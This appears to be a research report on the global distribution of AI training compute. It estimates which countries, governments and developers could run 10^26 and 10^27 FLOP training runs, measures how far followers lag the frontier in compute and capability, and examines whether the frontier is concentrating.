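Many more countries have enough chips to train at these scales than have a developer that has done so. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 of these, or 0.17% of the total, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 1.7%. About 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

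According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves 18%, or roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents, for all other countries. At most ten of them could have enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and only if the chips were split almost equally among those ten.

A more realistic distribution gives a lower number. Suppose 40 countries share the 3.1 million so that the second has half as many as the first, the third has a third as many as the first, and so on. Two would have enough for 10^27 FLOP, 24 for 10^26 and all 40 for 10^25. Adding the United States and China brings the totals to 4, 26 and 42. The true distribution is unknown, and a country's chips may be in many small sites with different owners, which would make one large run difficult.

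Data on individual sites are more reliable. Globaia's *The Build-out* charts Epoch AI's records of 86 large data centres, which researchers identified from company announcements and permits and checked against satellite images. The table combines some of these sites with Epoch AI's newer estimates and gives the time each would need for a training run at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
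|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceX | About 1.1 million | 3 | 26 |
| Stargate UAE (expected in December 2026) | G42 (likely) | 253,000 | 12 | 116 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 36 | 361 |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave | 50,800 | 58 | 580 |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 46,500 | 63 | 630 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 31,900 | 92 | 920 |

Norway and Australia each have a single site that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months, although neither country has a developer on the 10^25 list. The Norwegian site belongs to CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and Globaia lists OpenAI as a speculative user. Norway's government could regulate the site or restrict its power supply, but that wouldn't give Norway its own model.

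Stargate UAE could make the UAE the second country, after the United States, known to have enough chips in one place for a training run of about 10^27 FLOP. As of November 18, 2026, Epoch AI recorded no operating capacity there. It expected the first two buildings to open at the start of December, but it based this on satellite images from November 2025 and the progress of a similar site in Ajman. It projects that the site will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. US export policy could slow this growth, because under reported agreements G42 or Oracle can apparently buy only 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

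Some rankings count planned chips as if they were already running. Voronoi (2025) listed the UAE as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That is more than the whole world had, and each chip would have to be over 120 times as fast as an H100.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for Europe's future in AI, estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, mostly in the Nordic countries. That is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of 10^27 FLOP if all the chips could work together. The forecast projects that capacity will reach 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031.

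These figures include Norway and the UK. For the European Union alone, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found 50,000 H100-equivalents in operation in March 2025. Its data cover an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the EU probably had 250,000 to 500,000. Together, EU members may already have had enough for 10^27 FLOP, but individually they had much less.

**The UK, Japan, South Korea and India.** Pilz and colleagues describe the UK and Japan, both traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI supercomputers. All four countries are still likely to have the 0.17% of world capacity that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs, but none clearly has enough for 10^27. Their planned capacity is much larger. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW in South Korea and of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW in India. It also lists a UK site of more than 500 MW and says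 that Japan has plans for sites of several hundred MW.

A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 260 megawatts, not counting cooling, judging by the Melbourne site, which uses Nvidia's GB300 chips. If companies built everything on Europe 2031's list, at least 16 countries would have that much: the United States, China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France, Portugal, the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and the UK. Many of these projects will not be ready until around 2031. If the largest run grows fivefold a year again, 10^27 FLOP will be a tenth of the largest run by about mid-2028.

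### Governments that own enough chips

Pilz and colleagues classify an AI supercomputer as public if a government or university owns it, and private if a company does. A third group covers systems with both kinds of owner and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The public share of computing performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. The actual fall was probably larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

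In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the dataset was Summit, at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 12 weeks at 40% utilization. The US government therefore owned enough chips for a training run of that size about four years before OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model at that scale. The government had designed Summit for many kinds of scientific research, and nobody trained a model of that size on it.

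As of March 2025, the largest known public supercomputer was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its performance was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 22% of xAI's Colossus. That is enough for 10^26 FLOP in 66 days, so the US government could train a model near the frontier if it used the whole machine and matched a company's utilization. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly two years.

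The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. If that pace had continued, the largest public machine would now be equivalent to about 140,000 H100s, less than half of what a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs. All the public systems that Pilz and colleagues found, including those of universities, together had the performance of about 180,000 H100s. Even if pooled, they would have needed more than five months for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

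Several governments probably have enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run, since it needs less than 2% of that public total. The former supercomputing powers, including the UK, Germany and Japan, are the most likely to. China may have a state-owned machine that could reach 10^26 FLOP. Its Sunway OceanLight supercomputer has more than 100,000 processors, but few details are public, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the processors count as AI chips.

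The count also depends on whether state-owned companies are included. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so one could say that a government-controlled organization has already trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. If control includes the legal power to requisition private chips in an emergency, the American and Chinese governments could use far more chips than they own. Ownership figures also leave out chips that public bodies can rent from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

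### How large a run China could do

China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Whether it could manage 10^27 FLOP depends on how many of those chips one developer could bring together.

Cottier and Bye (2026) examine one of China's largest data center sites in the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Huawei, the country's biggest designer of AI chips, built the campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then calculated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They left out one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. Three of the four remaining buildings seemed to be running, judging partly by motion blur on the cooling tower fans.

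To estimate which chips Horinger held, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs its chips about four months after selling them. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity.

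Horinger could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days at 40% utilization, or in 81 days at the low end of the interval. Utilization might be lower on Huawei's chips, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. At 25% utilization, the 36-day run would take 58 days. One site in China is enough to train near the frontier today, since the largest known run used much less compute than the largest data centre could provide.

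That would change if a developer used all of Colossus 2 for one run. A 100-day run there could reach almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while one at Horinger would reach 2.8 × 10^26, less than a tenth as much. Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it will have 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and 141,000 by February 2028, when a fifth AI building should open with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips.

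#### Pooling several sites

In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's in Wuhu. If all three are about the same size, they could together perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilization. Training would probably take longer because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. The sites also have different owners and existing users.

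Inner Mongolia as a whole has much more. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the region's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s). That equals about 370,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 180,000 if it is for 8-bit. Xinhua does not specify which, and the total may include machines unsuitable for training large models.

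Some of the largest Chinese projects are still mostly plans. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that a 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would be roughly the size of Horinger today. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) says the campus that the energy company Envision opened in Ulanqab in August is the world's largest single AI computing facility. But the campus's 2 GW capacity is the planned total. Even if it used all 2 GW at Horinger's efficiency, it would hold slightly less than a million H100-equivalents.

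Public data on China are incomplete. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's chart are Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds for the same reason.

#### The supply of Chinese chips

Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even at 40% utilization, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 385,000 chips, or 42% of those sold. A 10^26 FLOP run of the same length would need 4%. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at the same utilization, but the chip and parameter counts aren't enough to determine how much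 compute Meituan used.

Huawei may have depended on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for much of this supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each 910C contains two. The 910Cs and 910Bs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. Some of those dies probably came from Chinese factories, but the comparison suggests that past sales are a poor guide to how many chips China can make without TSMC.

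The main bottleneck now is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It also expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory by then and to get nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

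#### Foreign chips in China and abroad

Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ partly because they measure different things. Yam News (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of their total computing performance, because it relies more on slower chips. Europe 2031 calculates China's share as 11.5% by electrical power but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

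The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain much of the difference between it and the 10% figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The median implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, close to 10% of the world total. Epoch AI made two separate estimates of smuggling, one from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from the resale market inside China, and their ranges overlapped substantially.

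Official Chinese figures are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a total of 788,000 petaflops of 16-bit compute in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, and a forecast of just over a million by the end of that year. By any of these estimates, China has enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The obstacle is that the chips belong to many companies and are spread over many sites.

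Legal imports could help one company get enough chips. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so this stock has more computing power than seven Horingers and could support two runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. Several large Chinese internet companies had already received about 10,000 H200s each, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take most of a year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

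Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. As of May 2026, the United States set no limit on how much cloud computing they could rent, even on Nvidia's newest chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). The post found no public figure for how much they were using. A developer that rented 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without bringing any more chips into China. The run would count for China if runs are grouped by the developer's home country, and for the host country if they are grouped by where the chips are. The US restrictions introduced in November 2026 could make such a run harder to repeat.

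## How long followers take to reach a given scale

Many more firms and countries have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP than are known to have done one. A developer's compute lag is the time between any developer's first run at a given scale and its own first run at that scale. Its capability lag is the time between any developer's first model at a given level of performance and its own first model at that level.

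A follower's lag in capability can differ widely from its lag in compute. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, then the strongest model whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download. It was about six months behind the leading models in capability and almost three years behind in compute.

### How growth determines the compute lag

Suppose the frontier grows g-fold a year, and a follower's largest run uses a fraction r of the compute of the largest run to date. The frontier was at the follower's scale L years ago, where g^L = 1/r. Solving for L gives:

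compute lag in years = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

If the frontier grows fivefold per year, a follower at one-tenth of the frontier is ln(10)/ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years behind. The table gives the lag for other cases.

| Follower's share of the frontier | Frontier grows 4x a year | 5x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One-tenth | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| One-hundredth | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

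The lag then shrinks or lengthens depending on how fast the follower's runs grow. If the frontier is at 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, a follower at 10^26 FLOP that grows threefold a year needs ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In that time the frontier grows about 29-fold.

| Years from now | Frontier (FLOP) | Follower (FLOP) | Follower's share | Compute lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
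| 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 2.1 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 3% | 2.1 |

The follower starts exactly at the cutoff for being near the frontier and immediately falls below it. Two years later it reaches the fixed threshold of 10^27 FLOP, even though it is further behind the frontier than when it started. Threefold growth is not slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the same rate for OpenAI's spending on compute, and fourfold for Anthropic's.

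The frontier has grown more slowly since July 2025. If it only doubled each year, the same follower would still reach 10^27 FLOP in 2.1 years, because that date depends only on its own growth. The frontier would then be at 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the follower, at 23% of that, would have stayed in the frontier count throughout.

The formula assumes that the record for training compute grows smoothly, but the record actually rises in jumps. A run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would use about a tenth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra, so the formula puts it 17 months behind. The actual lag would be 22 months, because Grok-3 jumped past 10^26 FLOP in February 2025.

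### Who reached 10^25 FLOP, and when

OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. The table lists each developer's first model above that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates, and the month the developer announced or released it. Alibaba's entry comes from a later dataset, in which Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative.

| Developer | First model at 10^25 FLOP or more | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
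|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 9 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 10 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | March 2024 | 12 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | May 2024 or later | 14 or more |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 15 |
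| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 30 |

ByteDance launched Doubao-pro in May 2024 and updated it later that year, so the estimate may be for a later version. 机器之心 dates Claude 3 Opus to February 2024, as Anthropic's chart does, but Anthropic released the model publicly on March 4.

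The median delay for the eleven followers on the mid-2025 list is 12 months. It is that short partly because GPT-4 far exceeded the threshold. Inflection-2, GLM-4, Mistral Large and Metabrain AI each used about half as much compute as GPT-4. By mid-2025, only seven of the eleven had matched GPT-4's compute, with a median delay of 16 months. Google took 9 months, ByteDance at least 14, Anthropic 15 (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Meta and Mistral 16, and xAI and Zhipu 17.

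Release dates also trail training dates, and the delay varies by developer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Inflection announced Inflection-2 as soon as training ended. Inflection-2 was therefore 8 months behind GPT-4 by announcement date but about 15 months behind by the date training ended.

A long delay can simply mean that a company started late. xAI launched publicly in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, and took another 13 months to release Grok-2. It was one of the last developers to pass 10^25 FLOP in 2024, but six months later it was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP.

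### Who reached 10^26 FLOP

For the developers that followed xAI past 10^26 FLOP, the estimates allow only ranges.

Anthropic was three months behind in passing 10^26 FLOP if Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the company's December 2026 disclosure makes that figure doubtful. If its first model above 10^26 was instead Mythos Preview (April 2026) or Fable 5 (June 2026), it was 14 or 16 months behind. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, which is a guess.

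OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok-3. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP, which is within the estimate's margin of error, OpenAI had no delay. If it didn't, OpenAI was probably still below 10^26 when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is 6.6 × 10^25. In that case, the first OpenAI model with a reported figure above the threshold is GPT-6 Astra, which was out by October 2026, at most 20 months after Grok-3. There are no usable estimates for Google's or Meta's recent models.

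Delays do not appear to be getting shorter. Within 22 months of GPT-4's release, ten other developers had passed 10^25 FLOP. In the 22 months since Grok-3's release, there is evidence of only two others passing 10^26 FLOP. The difference is probably due partly to secrecy and partly to developers such as Anthropic choosing smaller runs than they could afford.

### Capability lags in 2026

Most measurements of capability lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers offer only through their own services. Open-weight developers usually train with much less compute than the leaders, so the comparison is a good test of how closely capability follows compute.

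Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models in the world. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

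This test is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different combined index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. The measured lag therefore depends on how recently a strong open model came out.

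The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In 2026, it was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cybersecurity tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. The lag in AISI's earlier tests was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of partly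 built furniture.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. The compute lag formula works here too, with task length in place of compute:

5.5 × ln(1.74) / ln(2) ≈ 4.4 months

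In the same data, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four.

All these figures probably understate how far followers trail the leaders' best models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index in November 2026, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model at the time, scored 179.4.

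The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Llama 3.1-405B was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure when it came out in July 2024. But SemiAnalysis, which averages four tests from each period, finds that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, until that same release.

### Why capability spreads faster than compute

According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

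The difference was larger for Kimi K2.5. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 148 on the ECI, about level with Grok 4 at 147, but used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. GPT-4 had already used more than that in March 2023, so Kimi K2.5's compute lag was 34 months. GPT-5, the first model to score higher than Kimi K2.5, came out less than six months before it.

Better algorithms are part of the reason. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when a dollar spent on training buys more performance each year. Their model has two steps. Hardware turns an investment i into an amount of compute, f_h(i), and algorithms turn that compute into performance:

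performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

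These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that leaders as well as followers get more performance for the same money.

Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is always the first to train a model with each new ability, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach.

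Adding algorithms to the lag formula shows how much of the short capability lag this can explain. Suppose performance depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves a-fold a year for everyone at once. Then:

capability lag in years = ln(1/r) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

If a follower has one-tenth of the leader's compute and the frontier grows fivefold a year, the follower's compute lag is 17 months. Its capability lag is 10 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 7 months if it improves tenfold. Faster efficiency gains for everyone shorten the capability lag, even though the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute.

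The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 60% share would mean that algorithms improve elevenfold a year and that the capability lag is 7 months. An 80% share would give a lag of about 3 months, close to the shortest measured, but algorithms would have to improve more than 600-fold a year. Equal access to better algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference. For Kimi K2.5, with about a hundredth of the frontier's compute, even an elevenfold yearly improvement in algorithms would give a lag of 13 months, twice the lag in Epoch AI's data.

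Followers can also save compute by distilling a leader's model instead of doing a training run as large as the leader's. They can do this only once that model is available, so distillation shortens the lag but doesn't remove it.

Followers can also draw on published research. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe many of their methods in technical reports, which gives new developers a starting point. Leading American companies now publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its paper on GPT-4, which gave almost no information on design or data. They think such methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

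Post-training also raises capability without a larger pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, but 机器之心 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. A follower with a good base model can make similar gains for much less than a new one would cost. It may also be able to skip pretraining, the most expensive step, by using weights that another company has released.

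### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown's simple model leaves out several advantages the leaders have. Large investors have increased their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap in compute. They also employ many of the best researchers and keep their discoveries secret, so efficiency does not improve equally for everyone.

Some algorithmic discoveries also improve efficiency more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves almost nothing in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A follower that learned of such a method would benefit less than the leader because its runs are smaller.

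Performance ceilings, by contrast, help followers catch up, because once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, further investment brings the leader little. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of reading handwritten digits, at which programs had passed 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. For tasks like this, the number of developers near the frontier of compute is a poor guide to who can offer a good product.

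### Access and leadership in 2026

The most striking evidence for the access effect in 2026 is a company's report on its own work. In September, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported that the start-up, which develops AI for coding, had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model before any post-training) with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used about half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost around $500,000. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, did better than all the open base models Magic tested. Magic calculates that getting the same result with DeepSeek's method would cost more than $100 million.

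Magic measured how well each model predicted text that Magic had kept out of its own training data. It then fitted a curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its method needs to match each rival. The estimated reduction in compute relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on private computer code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on solutions to maths problems. Among the research papers, it ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science.

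The figure of 50 therefore applies to particular kinds of text. Magic chose its training data to suit coding and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. The comparison also covers only pretraining, so a match between base models does not mean Magic has a finished product as good as DeepSeek's. Magic cites much smaller gains over Kimi K2 for other developers' models: 2.5-fold for Kimi K3, which came out a year later, and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark.

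Even so, a small company with a few million dollars was apparently able to train a base model as good as the best open ones. Neither count in this report would include it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so Magic's larger run was around 1.5 × 10^24, well below 10^25. Better algorithms don't help a developer reach a fixed compute threshold, and they give it less reason to cross one. Cheaper chips do help. If computing per dollar keeps improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP that costs $14 million today would cost about $6 million in two years.

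The leaders have gained from better algorithms too. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 made Anthropic's training about three times as efficient, which would cut the compute needed for a model as good as Fable 5 from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26. Anthropic has also used its advances to train stronger models, and its best pretraining loss fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November.

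According to Epoch AI, every model at the capability frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with a range of 4 to 14. These lags also fit Pilz, Heim and Brown's account, since followers keep reaching the leaders' earlier results without overtaking them.

But the developer with the largest run has not always had the best model. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scored 147 on the ECI. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 13% as much compute. The margins of error for the two scores overlap, and both compute figures are speculative, but xAI's extra compute clearly did not give it a proportionate lead. Among developers with this much compute, differences in algorithms and post-training can outweigh a severalfold difference in training compute.

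## Whether the frontier is concentrating

Among the known models, more organizations are passing fixed compute thresholds. Whether the frontier is narrowing depends on how one measures concentration. The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute has grown, but there is little sign that one or two of them are pulling away from the others.

### Three measures of concentration

The frontier count is the simplest measure, but it doesn't reflect differences in compute within the tenfold range. If one developer uses 90 units of compute and another uses 10, both count as near the frontier.

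The leaders' share of all AI compute shows how much is left for everyone else, but not how evenly compute is spread among the leaders.

The effective number of developers fills that gap. It is the number of equal-sized developers that would be as concentrated as the real ones. With s standing for each developer's share of the group's compute:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...)

Five equal developers give an effective number of 5. The two developers with 90 and 10 units give 1/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2, because the smaller one adds little. Competition authorities use the sum in the denominator, the Herfindahl index, to judge how concentrated a market is.

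At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In that order, their shares were 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%:

1 / (0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100²) ≈ 4.5

The table compares the measures over time. The developers' share and the effective number are calculations from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Measure | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
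|---|---|---|---|
| Developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 11 | 12 or more |
| Developers known to be near the frontier | 3 or more | 12 or more | 4 or more |
| Five leading developers' fleets as a share of all AI compute sold | No estimate | 22% | 31% |
| Five largest chip owners' share of AI compute | No estimate | 63% (early 2024) | 71% |
| Effective number among the five leading developers | About 4 at most | 4.6 | 4.5 |

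Both share measures support the claim that the frontier was concentrating in 2024 and 2025, but the effective number does not support it for any part of 2023–2025. The frontier count rose in 2024 and then fell by more than half, but nearly all of the fall came in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Later counts leave out developers whose compute is unknown, so they can't show whether the frontier kept narrowing.

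### How equal the five largest developers are

Epoch AI also estimated the five fleets for the end of 2024:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 3.8x |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 4.5x |
| Meta | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 4.0x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 5.7x |
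| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 3.0x |

The medians give an effective number of 4.6 for 2024 and 4.5 for 2025. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. Moving one developer at a time to either end of its interval gives 3.7 to 4.7 for 2024 and 4.1 to 4.6 for 2025. Moving all five to whichever ends make the group least or most equal gives 3.0 to 5.0 for 2024 and 3.6 to 4.9 for 2025, though the errors are unlikely to combine this way. The lower figures depend most on Google DeepMind, because its fleet could be much larger than the median and nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips.

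The choice of method changes the effective number about as much as the passage of a year does. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, the alternative estimate based on cloud spending was 506,000, which would lower the effective number from 4.6 to 4.3. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic also include chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their customers, since Anthropic pays for them, but its figures for OpenAI probably leave out similar chips at Microsoft. Adding 25% to OpenAI's fleet, roughly Epoch AI's high estimate for those chips, would lower the effective number for 2025 to 4.3.

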